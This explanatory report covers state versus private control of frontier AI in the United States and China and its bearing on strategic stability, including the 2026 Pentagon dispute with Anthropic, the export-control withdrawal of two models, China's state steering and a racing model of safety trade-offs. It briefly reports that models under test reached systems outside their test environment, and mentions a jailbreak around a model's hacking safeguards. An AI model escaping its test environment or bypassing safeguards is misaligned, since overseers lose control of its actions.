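# State versus private control of AI development and its effects on strategic stability

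## What does it mean for a state or a company to control AI, and what is strategic stability?

The debate over state and private control of AI is about whether the main decisions on the most capable AI systems are made by the companies that build them or by the governments of the countries where those companies work. A small number of firms in the United States and China produce these systems, and the two countries hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind them, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). These firms are known as frontier developers or frontier labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and the Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

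The debate is partly domestic, concerning safety, markets and democratic accountability, and partly about war and peace. The United States and China are nuclear-armed rivals, and if their leaders come to believe that AI will decide the balance of power, each has reason to hurry, to suspect the other and perhaps to strike first. Putting governments in charge of AI might ease that rivalry or worsen it. Both views have serious defenders, who disagree partly because people use the words "control" and "stability" loosely.

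### Owning a developer and controlling it

Whoever controls an AI developer makes its key decisions, and this may not be whoever owns its shares and takes its profits. At a frontier developer, the five most important decisions are what to train, who gets access to the result, when to release it, which uses to refuse, and who holds the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An owner would ordinarily expect to make all five decisions, but a government can take most of them away from the owner without buying any shares.

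The clearest example dates from 12 June 2026. Anthropic received an export-control directive that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred every foreign national from the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company switched both models off for everybody because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It complied although it judged the jailbreak it had seen to be minor.

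Within hours, Anthropic had lost control over access to its models and their release. It was already in dispute with the Pentagon over which military uses it could refuse. It kept the weights, though some of its own staff could no longer use the models, and it could still choose what to train next. Its ownership did not change. Anthropic is an interested party, and the full details remain classified or disputed, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). But whoever was right about the jailbreak, Anthropic lost some forms of control while keeping others.

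The government may not need a formal order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), regards such requests as voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

A state can also own part of an AI company without controlling it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that governments hold small stakes in AI companies through a separate public fund, with voting rights capped or suspended and no special power over what the models produce. The state would then decide almost nothing, though Kalash worries that it might be lenient with a company in which it had money. A state could also decide who trains models without owning a developer.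 *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government could monopolise the necessary compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs) and so impose a de facto ban on frontier training outside its own project.

### From reporting duties to nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) call the middle of this range "soft nationalization": a government adds control over a private organisation piece by piece, as its security concerns seem to demand, without taking full ownership. They use "total nationalization" for cases where the government takes full ownership and control.

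They list thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from light to heavy. A government might ask developers to report large training runs, then require approval before each run, then license the developers, and at the extreme ban training. It could also take a minority stake of 10 to 25 per cent in a company, or a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, and eventually buy the whole company.

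Cheng and Katzke list options for a government but do not say in what order it would use them. The Cairo Review essay sets out a likely sequence for the United States, and precedents from Cheng and Katzke's list fit each stage fairly well.

| Stage | What the government gains | American precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on models, compute clusters and incidents; evaluations | Resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
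| Conditional permission | A say over training runs, risky deployments, users and the release of weights | Drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration; export licences for arms |
| Operational integration | Classified development, priority access to chips and power, secure facilities | The War Industries Board of the First World War; Lockheed's secretive Skunk Works |
| Hard nationalization | Ownership, and with it all five decisions | General Motors in 2009 (a majority stake); the railway company Conrail in 1976 |

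According to the essay, hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if the earlier stages disappoint the government or a crisis occurs. The essay lists several developments that could move Washington to a later stage: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough. The June 2026 directive belongs to the stage of conditional permission, which officials seem to have reached by improvising.

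The ladder fits China less well because the Chinese government starts partway up it. The government already directs private firms without owning them, through plans, procurement, standards, licensing and party or government channels, an approach termed "state steering" in the essay. Beijing therefore has less need to seize a lab. It also has a reason not to, since a seized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

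Cheng and Katzke think a full takeover is also unlikely in the United States. They expect American policymakers to see it as a threat to the country's lead, because it would remove the competition, incentives and variety of approaches that helped produce that lead. The practical and legal obstacles are also enormous. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion, and the big companies had closely integrated their AI labs with the rest of their business. The government may not need to own anything, because some combination of less drastic measures would meet nearly all its security concerns.

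The argument from need is the strongest of these. The others describe drawbacks that a government might well accept if it were convinced that AI would decide the balance of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected this when he predicted a single national project. Cheng and Katzke allow for that outcome as a last resort. Events so far have supported their view, since by late 2026 the US government had intervened heavily in the release of models but had not taken over any frontier developer.

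Early readers of the essay pointed out a weakness in the term "soft nationalization". Most industries face a good deal of regulation, and nobody calls a government contract or a reporting duty nationalization. Cheng and Katzke conceded this for many of the individual levers. The term works better when several levers, such as reporting, licensing, classified work and a veto over customers, all apply to one company and together amount to more than ordinary regulation.

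### What strategic stability means

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear strategy that has never had one agreed meaning. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three uses. The broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations among states, and a less broad one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers. In the narrow sense, it means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union defined it narrowly as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The narrow sense is also the useful one for AI, if widened slightly to mean that rival states have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms against each other.

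Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns striking first. As Thomas Schelling explained in 1960, if each side's weapons can destroy the other's, each may fear losing its own if it waits, and that fear can push two states into war when their relations are already badly strained. Missile-carrying submarines reduced the pressure to strike first. They were hard to destroy, so a state that had them could wait, and for most of the Cold War their missiles were too inaccurate to threaten the other side's nuclear forces.

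Arms-race stability concerns the build-up of forces, and the textbook example is a case where it failed. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a limited long-range force until early 1962, when he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The news appears to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba, and a major build-up of long-range forces followed. Acton regards the two parts of strategic stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that thinks its forces are vulnerable can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move weapons within months or build new ones over years.

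He also limits how much the idea explains, since wars have political causes and stability matters once relations have already gone bad. States also want different things from strategic stability. Much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveys treats balance and symmetry as integral to it, and expresses doubt that the classic concept applies directly to a relationship in which the United States is stronger.

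*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which an early lead in AI speeds up the development of still better AI and quickly shifts the balance of power. A rival state that expects such a loop has a motive to sabotage the leader before the loop starts, which is a problem for crisis stability, and to take risks in starting its own, which is a problem for arms-race stability.

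It is also hard to judge who is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments could enter a war each believing it had a good chance of winning. Some analysts fear that AI will find the submarines and mobile launchers that deterrence depends on. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligent system were behind them. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear could make states quick to attack even if it were unjustified.

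Nuclear terms do not always fit AI. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. "Racing" is the safer term for developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would if no rival might get there first.

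### Alarm, misreading and power that nobody can check

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even when neither state is mistaken about the facts. Soviet leaders could know exactly how many missiles the United States had, accept that it had built them out of fear, and still feel obliged to build more of their own.

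A separate problem is strategic confusion, which is uncertainty among rival states about who makes the decisions in an AI programme, what it can do and what it is for. In the Cairo Review essay's example, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, and Chinese analysts take this as proof that Washington will not let a company's scruples override national security. American analysts often conclude from Chinese state steering that Beijing has effectively nationalized its labs. The essay treats both readings as incomplete. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. As of October 2026 the Trump administration had not published its framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders could not even tell which models it covered. Foreign governments presumably could not tell either.

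Two other terms, power concentration and lock-in, apply within countries as much as between them. Power is concentrated when so few people or organizations can make decisions that others can no longer check them, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that either companies or governments may hold this power. Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a distribution of power, becomes practically impossible to reverse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) links the two, arguing that regimes have always struggled to keep their supporters loyal and that AI systems with permanent values could remove this weakness.

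### Two opposed theses

One argument for state control is that it would make relations between rival states more stable. Fewer actors would be racing if a single authority in each country replaced several competing companies. Rivals would no longer have to guess whether a company or its government is in charge. And a government that commands its developers could sign a binding agreement to limit them, which no company can do on behalf of its competitors.

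*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a version of this, a public-private partnership led by the United States with its allies. It argues that one training site with several decision-makers would probably be safer and less prone to misuse than separate corporate projects, and that private companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions affecting all of humanity. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that credible American commitments not to trample adversaries might keep them from becoming alarmed enough to start a preventive war, at least if they are still unsure of American intentions. It expects such commitments to be much harder to make if adversaries are already confident that the United States intends the worst.

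The opposing view is that state control militarises AI, alarms rivals and removes checks on whoever governs. In this view, security agencies that direct AI development will shape it for security purposes, and a rival will see a weapons programme. The Cairo Review essay says the biggest danger, even under today's partial state control, is that each side mistakes the other's soft nationalization for hard militarization.

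Within a country, state control removes the company that might have refused a use of AI and the competitor that might have exposed one. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives its own party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the opposition. This hypothetical is hard to rule out because there are no public rules. Some supporters of public ownership also fear concentrated power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership because he thinks AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs.

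Much depends on which kind of state control a government chooses, a distinction missing from both theses. Anthropic objected to the June directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based in statute. A licensing office running such a process would show a rival who decides, and it need not turn any model into a weapon. A classified national programme would also settle who decides, but it would hide its purpose. The hardest problem is making a promise to limit development believable. This requires a government to have real command over its developers, which a rival who doubts that government's intentions has good reason to fear.

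## Who controls frontier AI in the United States and China today?

Companies in both countries still hold their models' weights and decide what to train. Most of the changes in 2026 were in the United States. Between February and July, the US government punished one developer for refusing two military uses, arranged to see new models early, and forced two models off the market. It did this without a new law from Congress, and courts may overturn some of these actions. The Chinese government started with more ways to direct its developers and has so far had little reason to take them over.

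### The reporting duties of 2023

In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful models report to the government. Developers had to share safety test results and information about large compute clusters, according to The Cairo Review essay. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, then began work on detailed reporting rules. These duties helped officials anticipate new models but did not let the government delay a model or choose its users.

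They also lasted only as long as the president wanted them. According to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order within hours of returning to office and counted the duty to share test results among his predecessor's "radical practices". In May 2025 his administration also withdrew a Biden rule that added model weights to the technologies needing an export licence. When officials wanted a model off the market a year later, they had neither the reporting duty nor the rule on weights and had to use other means.

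### Anthropic's two refused uses

Anthropic was already supplying its model Claude for classified government work when its dispute with the Pentagon began. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

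Trump and Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), they designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no American company had received such a designation before.

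The courts have split over the case, partly because Hegseth relied on two different statutes. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company challenged a designation under one procurement law in the California court and a second designation, under another law, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Anthropic has done well in court in California. Government lawyers retreated from much of the announced ban while defending it there. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, they told the judge that contractors could keep using Claude on work outside the department, and that the designation did not stop them from using it as a general tool to write software for the department's own security systems. The judge provisionally blocked the designation on 26 March, and later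 called the record the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim". In August the court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

The D.C. Circuit has sided with the government. In April it refused to pause the second designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as such a risk. Any developer that updates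 its models has that ability, so the same reasoning could apply to all of them.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. In late November, Morse expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

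There is a reasonable case for Hegseth's original demand. An elected government is accountable to voters for how it fights and spies, and a supplier that can veto lawful uses takes over part of that decision without being accountable to them. But this is mainly an argument for buying from another supplier, which the department could do. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The designation went beyond changing suppliers, and the California court's finding suggests that the reason was retaliation.

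The government's attempt to control Anthropic had mixed results. The government could not make Anthropic drop either prohibition, and it did not manage without the company's products. In early June, three months after the department ordered those products out of its systems, reports emerged that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's most capable model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks.

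### Early access, on paper voluntary

That model was Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April. Because Mythos could find unknown software flaws and chain them into working attacks, Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could repair their systems first. It added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies, then submitted a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. The administration approved the list before any order had given officials a say over who could use Mythos.

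The arrangement soon ran into trouble. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on The Washington Post, report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more organizations, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The episode still damaged trust, and the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before the events of June.

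Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, after pulling back an earlier version in late May. Under the order, a developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose which partners get it early. The government would therefore get access before the banks and software firms that need to repair their systems.

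All of this is formally voluntary, and one clause of the order says it is not to be read as a licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that it would work as an involuntary licensing regime anyway. The government's actions ten days after the signing strongly supported that prediction.

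### How officials withdrew two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him.

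Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports differing accounts of the next day. An administration official said that colleagues spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic also maintains that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

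The letter imposing export controls arrived shortly after 5 p.m. Amodei realized that its terms would effectively take the models offline and called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. A US official told Axios that Lutnick said this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's answer is revealing because export controls are supposed to concern foreigners. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis at least plausible on its face. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A model's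 answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. It was also aimed at the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Someone who types a question into Fable gets a reply and never sees the weights or the code. The export office said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it had classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

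The department could reply that access amounts to release, because a rival that asks enough questions can train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing source code from the compiled version of a program, which programmers can do with effort. The rules still do not treat showing the compiled version to a foreigner as an export.

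The Harvard reading seems right on the text of the rules, but it did little to help Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties. It complied within five hours, before any court was likely to rule. An official who can shut off a company's main product by letter can also stop a release, whether or not a judge would later uphold the letter.

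The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but outside cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. If they were right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models instead.

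The Cairo Review essay attributes the warning to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud unit, and suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. Herrera and Nolan trace it more specifically to Amazon's researchers and to Jassy's calls. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and sold access to its models. Amazon could not order a withdrawal, and nobody has established that Jassy wanted one. But a cloud company that tests a developer's models and has access to the Treasury Secretary can start a process that the developer cannot stop.

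Restoring access to the models took almost three weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged its first changes inadequate, according to the official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. No published standard governed the process, and the heads of various agencies approved the changes one after another.

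Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards. It would assign staff to work with government evaluators and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Anthropic says some of this continues nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Still, the order of 2 June had only invited developers to offer access, and within a month Anthropic had committed to providing it, after losing its best products.

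### A licensing system or a veto?

OpenAI faced less difficulty with GPT-5.6. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one. The Center for American Progress considers these events together a de facto licensing system, and the Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar view in June.

The label fits the companies' position, since a developer with a powerful new model would now be reckless to release it without asking the government first. It fits the government's role less well, because a licensing office normally applies known standards to everyone, and the administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The power officials had acquired looks more like a veto they could use case by case.

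The framework that the administration completed in early August covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. Sources told Axios that it defines neither criterion clearly (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the 30-day review, developers are to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions. The government would thus learn much more about finished models than about those still in training.

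The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and rules out restricting them once they are public. It does nothing about Chinese developers, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

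Critics of this secrecy generally accept review in principle. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that security review before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses, but warned that a process built on White House discretion will become permanent. The Center for American Progress likewise accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts when that happens.

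### Promises without penalties

On 29 September Trump instead asked the companies to police themselves. Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

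The accord calls for four layers of controls at each company that trains and deploys frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and that keep it from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
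2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the fixes happen.

The concern about models breaking into systems was topical because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems outside the test environment.

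The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It gives the government almost no new control, because the auditors report to the company's board and not to any public official. Its text leaves room for future laws, and the signatories read it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

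Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, 2026). A task force does not by itself give anyone legal power over a developer. But choosing an intelligence chief to lead it fits a pattern, since the NSA already decides which models count as covered and helped decide when Anthropic's could return.

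### State steering in China

Chinese officials have less need to improvise. State steering works through many separate channels, which the Cairo Review essay lists.

Some of these channels are regulatory. Developers must file and register models, follow data rules and submit to cybersecurity reviews. These rules give the state influence well beyond what they formally require, because a company that needs an official's approval for its next product has good reason to listen to that official about its current one. Officials can also give informal "administrative guidance" or work through the Communist Party's links with firms.

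The Chinese state also influences AI developers through economic channels. The commission that oversees China's central state-owned enterprises has pushed them to invest in compute, support open-source collaboration and help spread AI through industry. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for government purchases of computing services, the leasing of compute, model evaluation, national monitoring, and managing AI risks throughout a system's life. A private developer that rents computing power from a state enterprise and sells to government customers stays formally independent, but the state affects its costs and revenue.

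Official doctrine supports private ownership within these limits. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirmed that private firms are an important part of China's "socialist market economy", in line with the party's broader commitment to support the public and private economies together. Official doctrine also favors "self-reliant and controllable" technology, which means depending less on foreign technology and ensuring that the state can govern important systems. None of this requires the state to own a developer. The doctrine is stricter for military AI, over which it gives the state final authority.

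The essay infers much of this from laws, plans and official slogans. These are good evidence of what the state can do and how it wants to describe its aims, but weaker evidence of how often officials actually block a model or change a company's plans, which they may do through phone calls that outsiders never hear about.

### Why Beijing has left its developers private

A state takeover could damage much of what China's leading developers depend on, including young engineers who could work elsewhere, contact with researchers abroad, and intense competition between firms in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. Developers also need freedom to try new designs and win commercial customers. Policy documents emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay, letting people move between companies and research institutes, and getting private firms the compute they need. The essay infers from this that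 officials know they cannot produce frontier AI by command alone.

This is persuasive as far as it goes. It explains why officials would hesitate in normal times, and the essay names five developments that could change their minds:

- A single company becomes indispensable to the state and resists its guidance, particularly on military or security matters.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
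- War or an acute crisis breaks out, over Taiwan for example, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- An American or allied developer crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
- Developers move their computing or their capital abroad in ways that Beijing cannot accept.

The fourth is perhaps the most important, according to the essay. It has a counterpart in Washington, where a Chinese breakthrough could push officials towards tighter control. Progress in either country could therefore lead the other's government to tighten control over its developers.

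Even then, Beijing would probably try other controls before seizing companies. It could tighten licensing, embed party officials more deeply in companies, require government access to models, ration compute, or restrict the use of models overseas. It would turn to formal nationalization only if these measures failed or if one company became both central and unmanageable.

### Stopping a release, demanding access, overriding a refusal

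| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | Companies | Companies, within state plans and with some dependence on state compute |
| Stop a release | The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds | Officials can use registration, security reviews and guidance |
| Demand early access | No general legal duty, but strong pressure to agree | Many means of pressure; compulsory access would be a further step |
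| Override a refused use | The government can exclude and penalise the company, and buy elsewhere | The state claims final authority over military uses |
| Hold the weights | Companies | Companies, unless they publish them |

The two governments are most alike in their power to stop a release. The American power is more abrupt and less certain in law, while the Chinese one is part of the ordinary supervision of companies. Moonshot and Alibaba publish advanced open models, which neither government can recall once the weights are out, so a veto works only before publication. The American framework does not apply to open models at all. The Cairo Review essay suggests that the June withdrawal may even have made Chinese open models more attractive abroad, since customers who download a model need not worry that Washington will switch it off.

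The United States and China differ less on state access to frontier models than their reputations suggest. According to the essay, neither country has a clear, general rule requiring developers to hand over every frontier model before release, though compulsory access is among the tougher measures Beijing might adopt later. Developers in both countries are likely to cooperate because they need the state's goodwill for other things.

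The two countries differ most sharply in whether AI companies openly refuse their governments. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, sued the government, and won in one court but lost in another. The essay describes nothing comparable in China, where the accepted answer to the dangers of military AI is stronger state control rather than a private company's veto. It also finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, whereas American agencies already use frontier models for intelligence work. The lack of evidence is of limited value because the Chinese system is secretive. But if Chinese developers are in fact not deeply involved, they may have had few occasions to refuse, and the American government has brought its companies further into security work while facing more resistance from them.

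## Would fewer developers race less?

If a government merged its country's AI developers into one project, that project would have no domestic competitors, so supporters of state control expect it to take more care. Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races since 2013, and in most of them fewer competitors mean less danger. But a rule that binds every company can work as well as a merger, and a foreign rival can undo a merger's benefit by catching up.

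### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later authors usually start from. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, which depends only on the winner's precautions.

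How hard a team competes depends on how much it minds losing. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad to it as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it has to give up some safety to do so. The runner-up's choice determines how much. Call the leader's safety *s* and the capability gap between the top two Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader avoids disaster with probability *s* and the runner-up values that outcome at 1 − *e*. So the runner-up stays behind as long as

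*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. If the gap is at least as large as *e*, it can choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) also uses it.

### A merger, worked through

Imagine a country with two developers, whose capabilities are 1.0 and 0.9, and a foreign rival at 0.6. Enmity is 0.5 all round.

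| Situation | Gap between the top two | Enmity | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers at home, rival at 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Home developers merge, rival stays at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Home developers merge, rival reaches 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The same, and enmity rises to 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% |

The merger helps so much because it removes the runner-up. Before the merger, the foreign rival was too far behind to affect anyone's choices. Afterwards, it becomes the runner-up. If it then catches up to 0.9, it is in the same position the second home developer was in, and the whole benefit disappears. If the merger also frightens the rival into treating defeat as a disaster, the result is worse than no merger.

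These figures assume that the merged project is exactly as capable as the stronger of the two original projects. Pooling talent might raise its capability to 1.1, which would be enough for complete safety. If researchers left in protest and its capability fell to 0.8, the risk would be 60 per cent.

Giving every developer the same level of enmity also overstates the merger's benefit. Two companies in the same country probably mind losing to each other less than two rival states do. If the foreign rival's enmity is 1 from the start and only the home developers' is 0.5, the merger cuts the risk from 80 to 60 per cent, rather than to 20, because the remaining competitor is the one that minds losing most.

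The example also assumes capabilities that favour having fewer teams. In the original model, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the published formula gives an average risk of about 53 per cent for three teams and 42 per cent for two. Fewer teams are still safer, but by much less than in the example.

Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead, since a team that learns of a close rival has a reason to cut corners. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a one-in-*n* chance of winning, and the risk with the same numbers is 33 per cent for three teams and zero for two.

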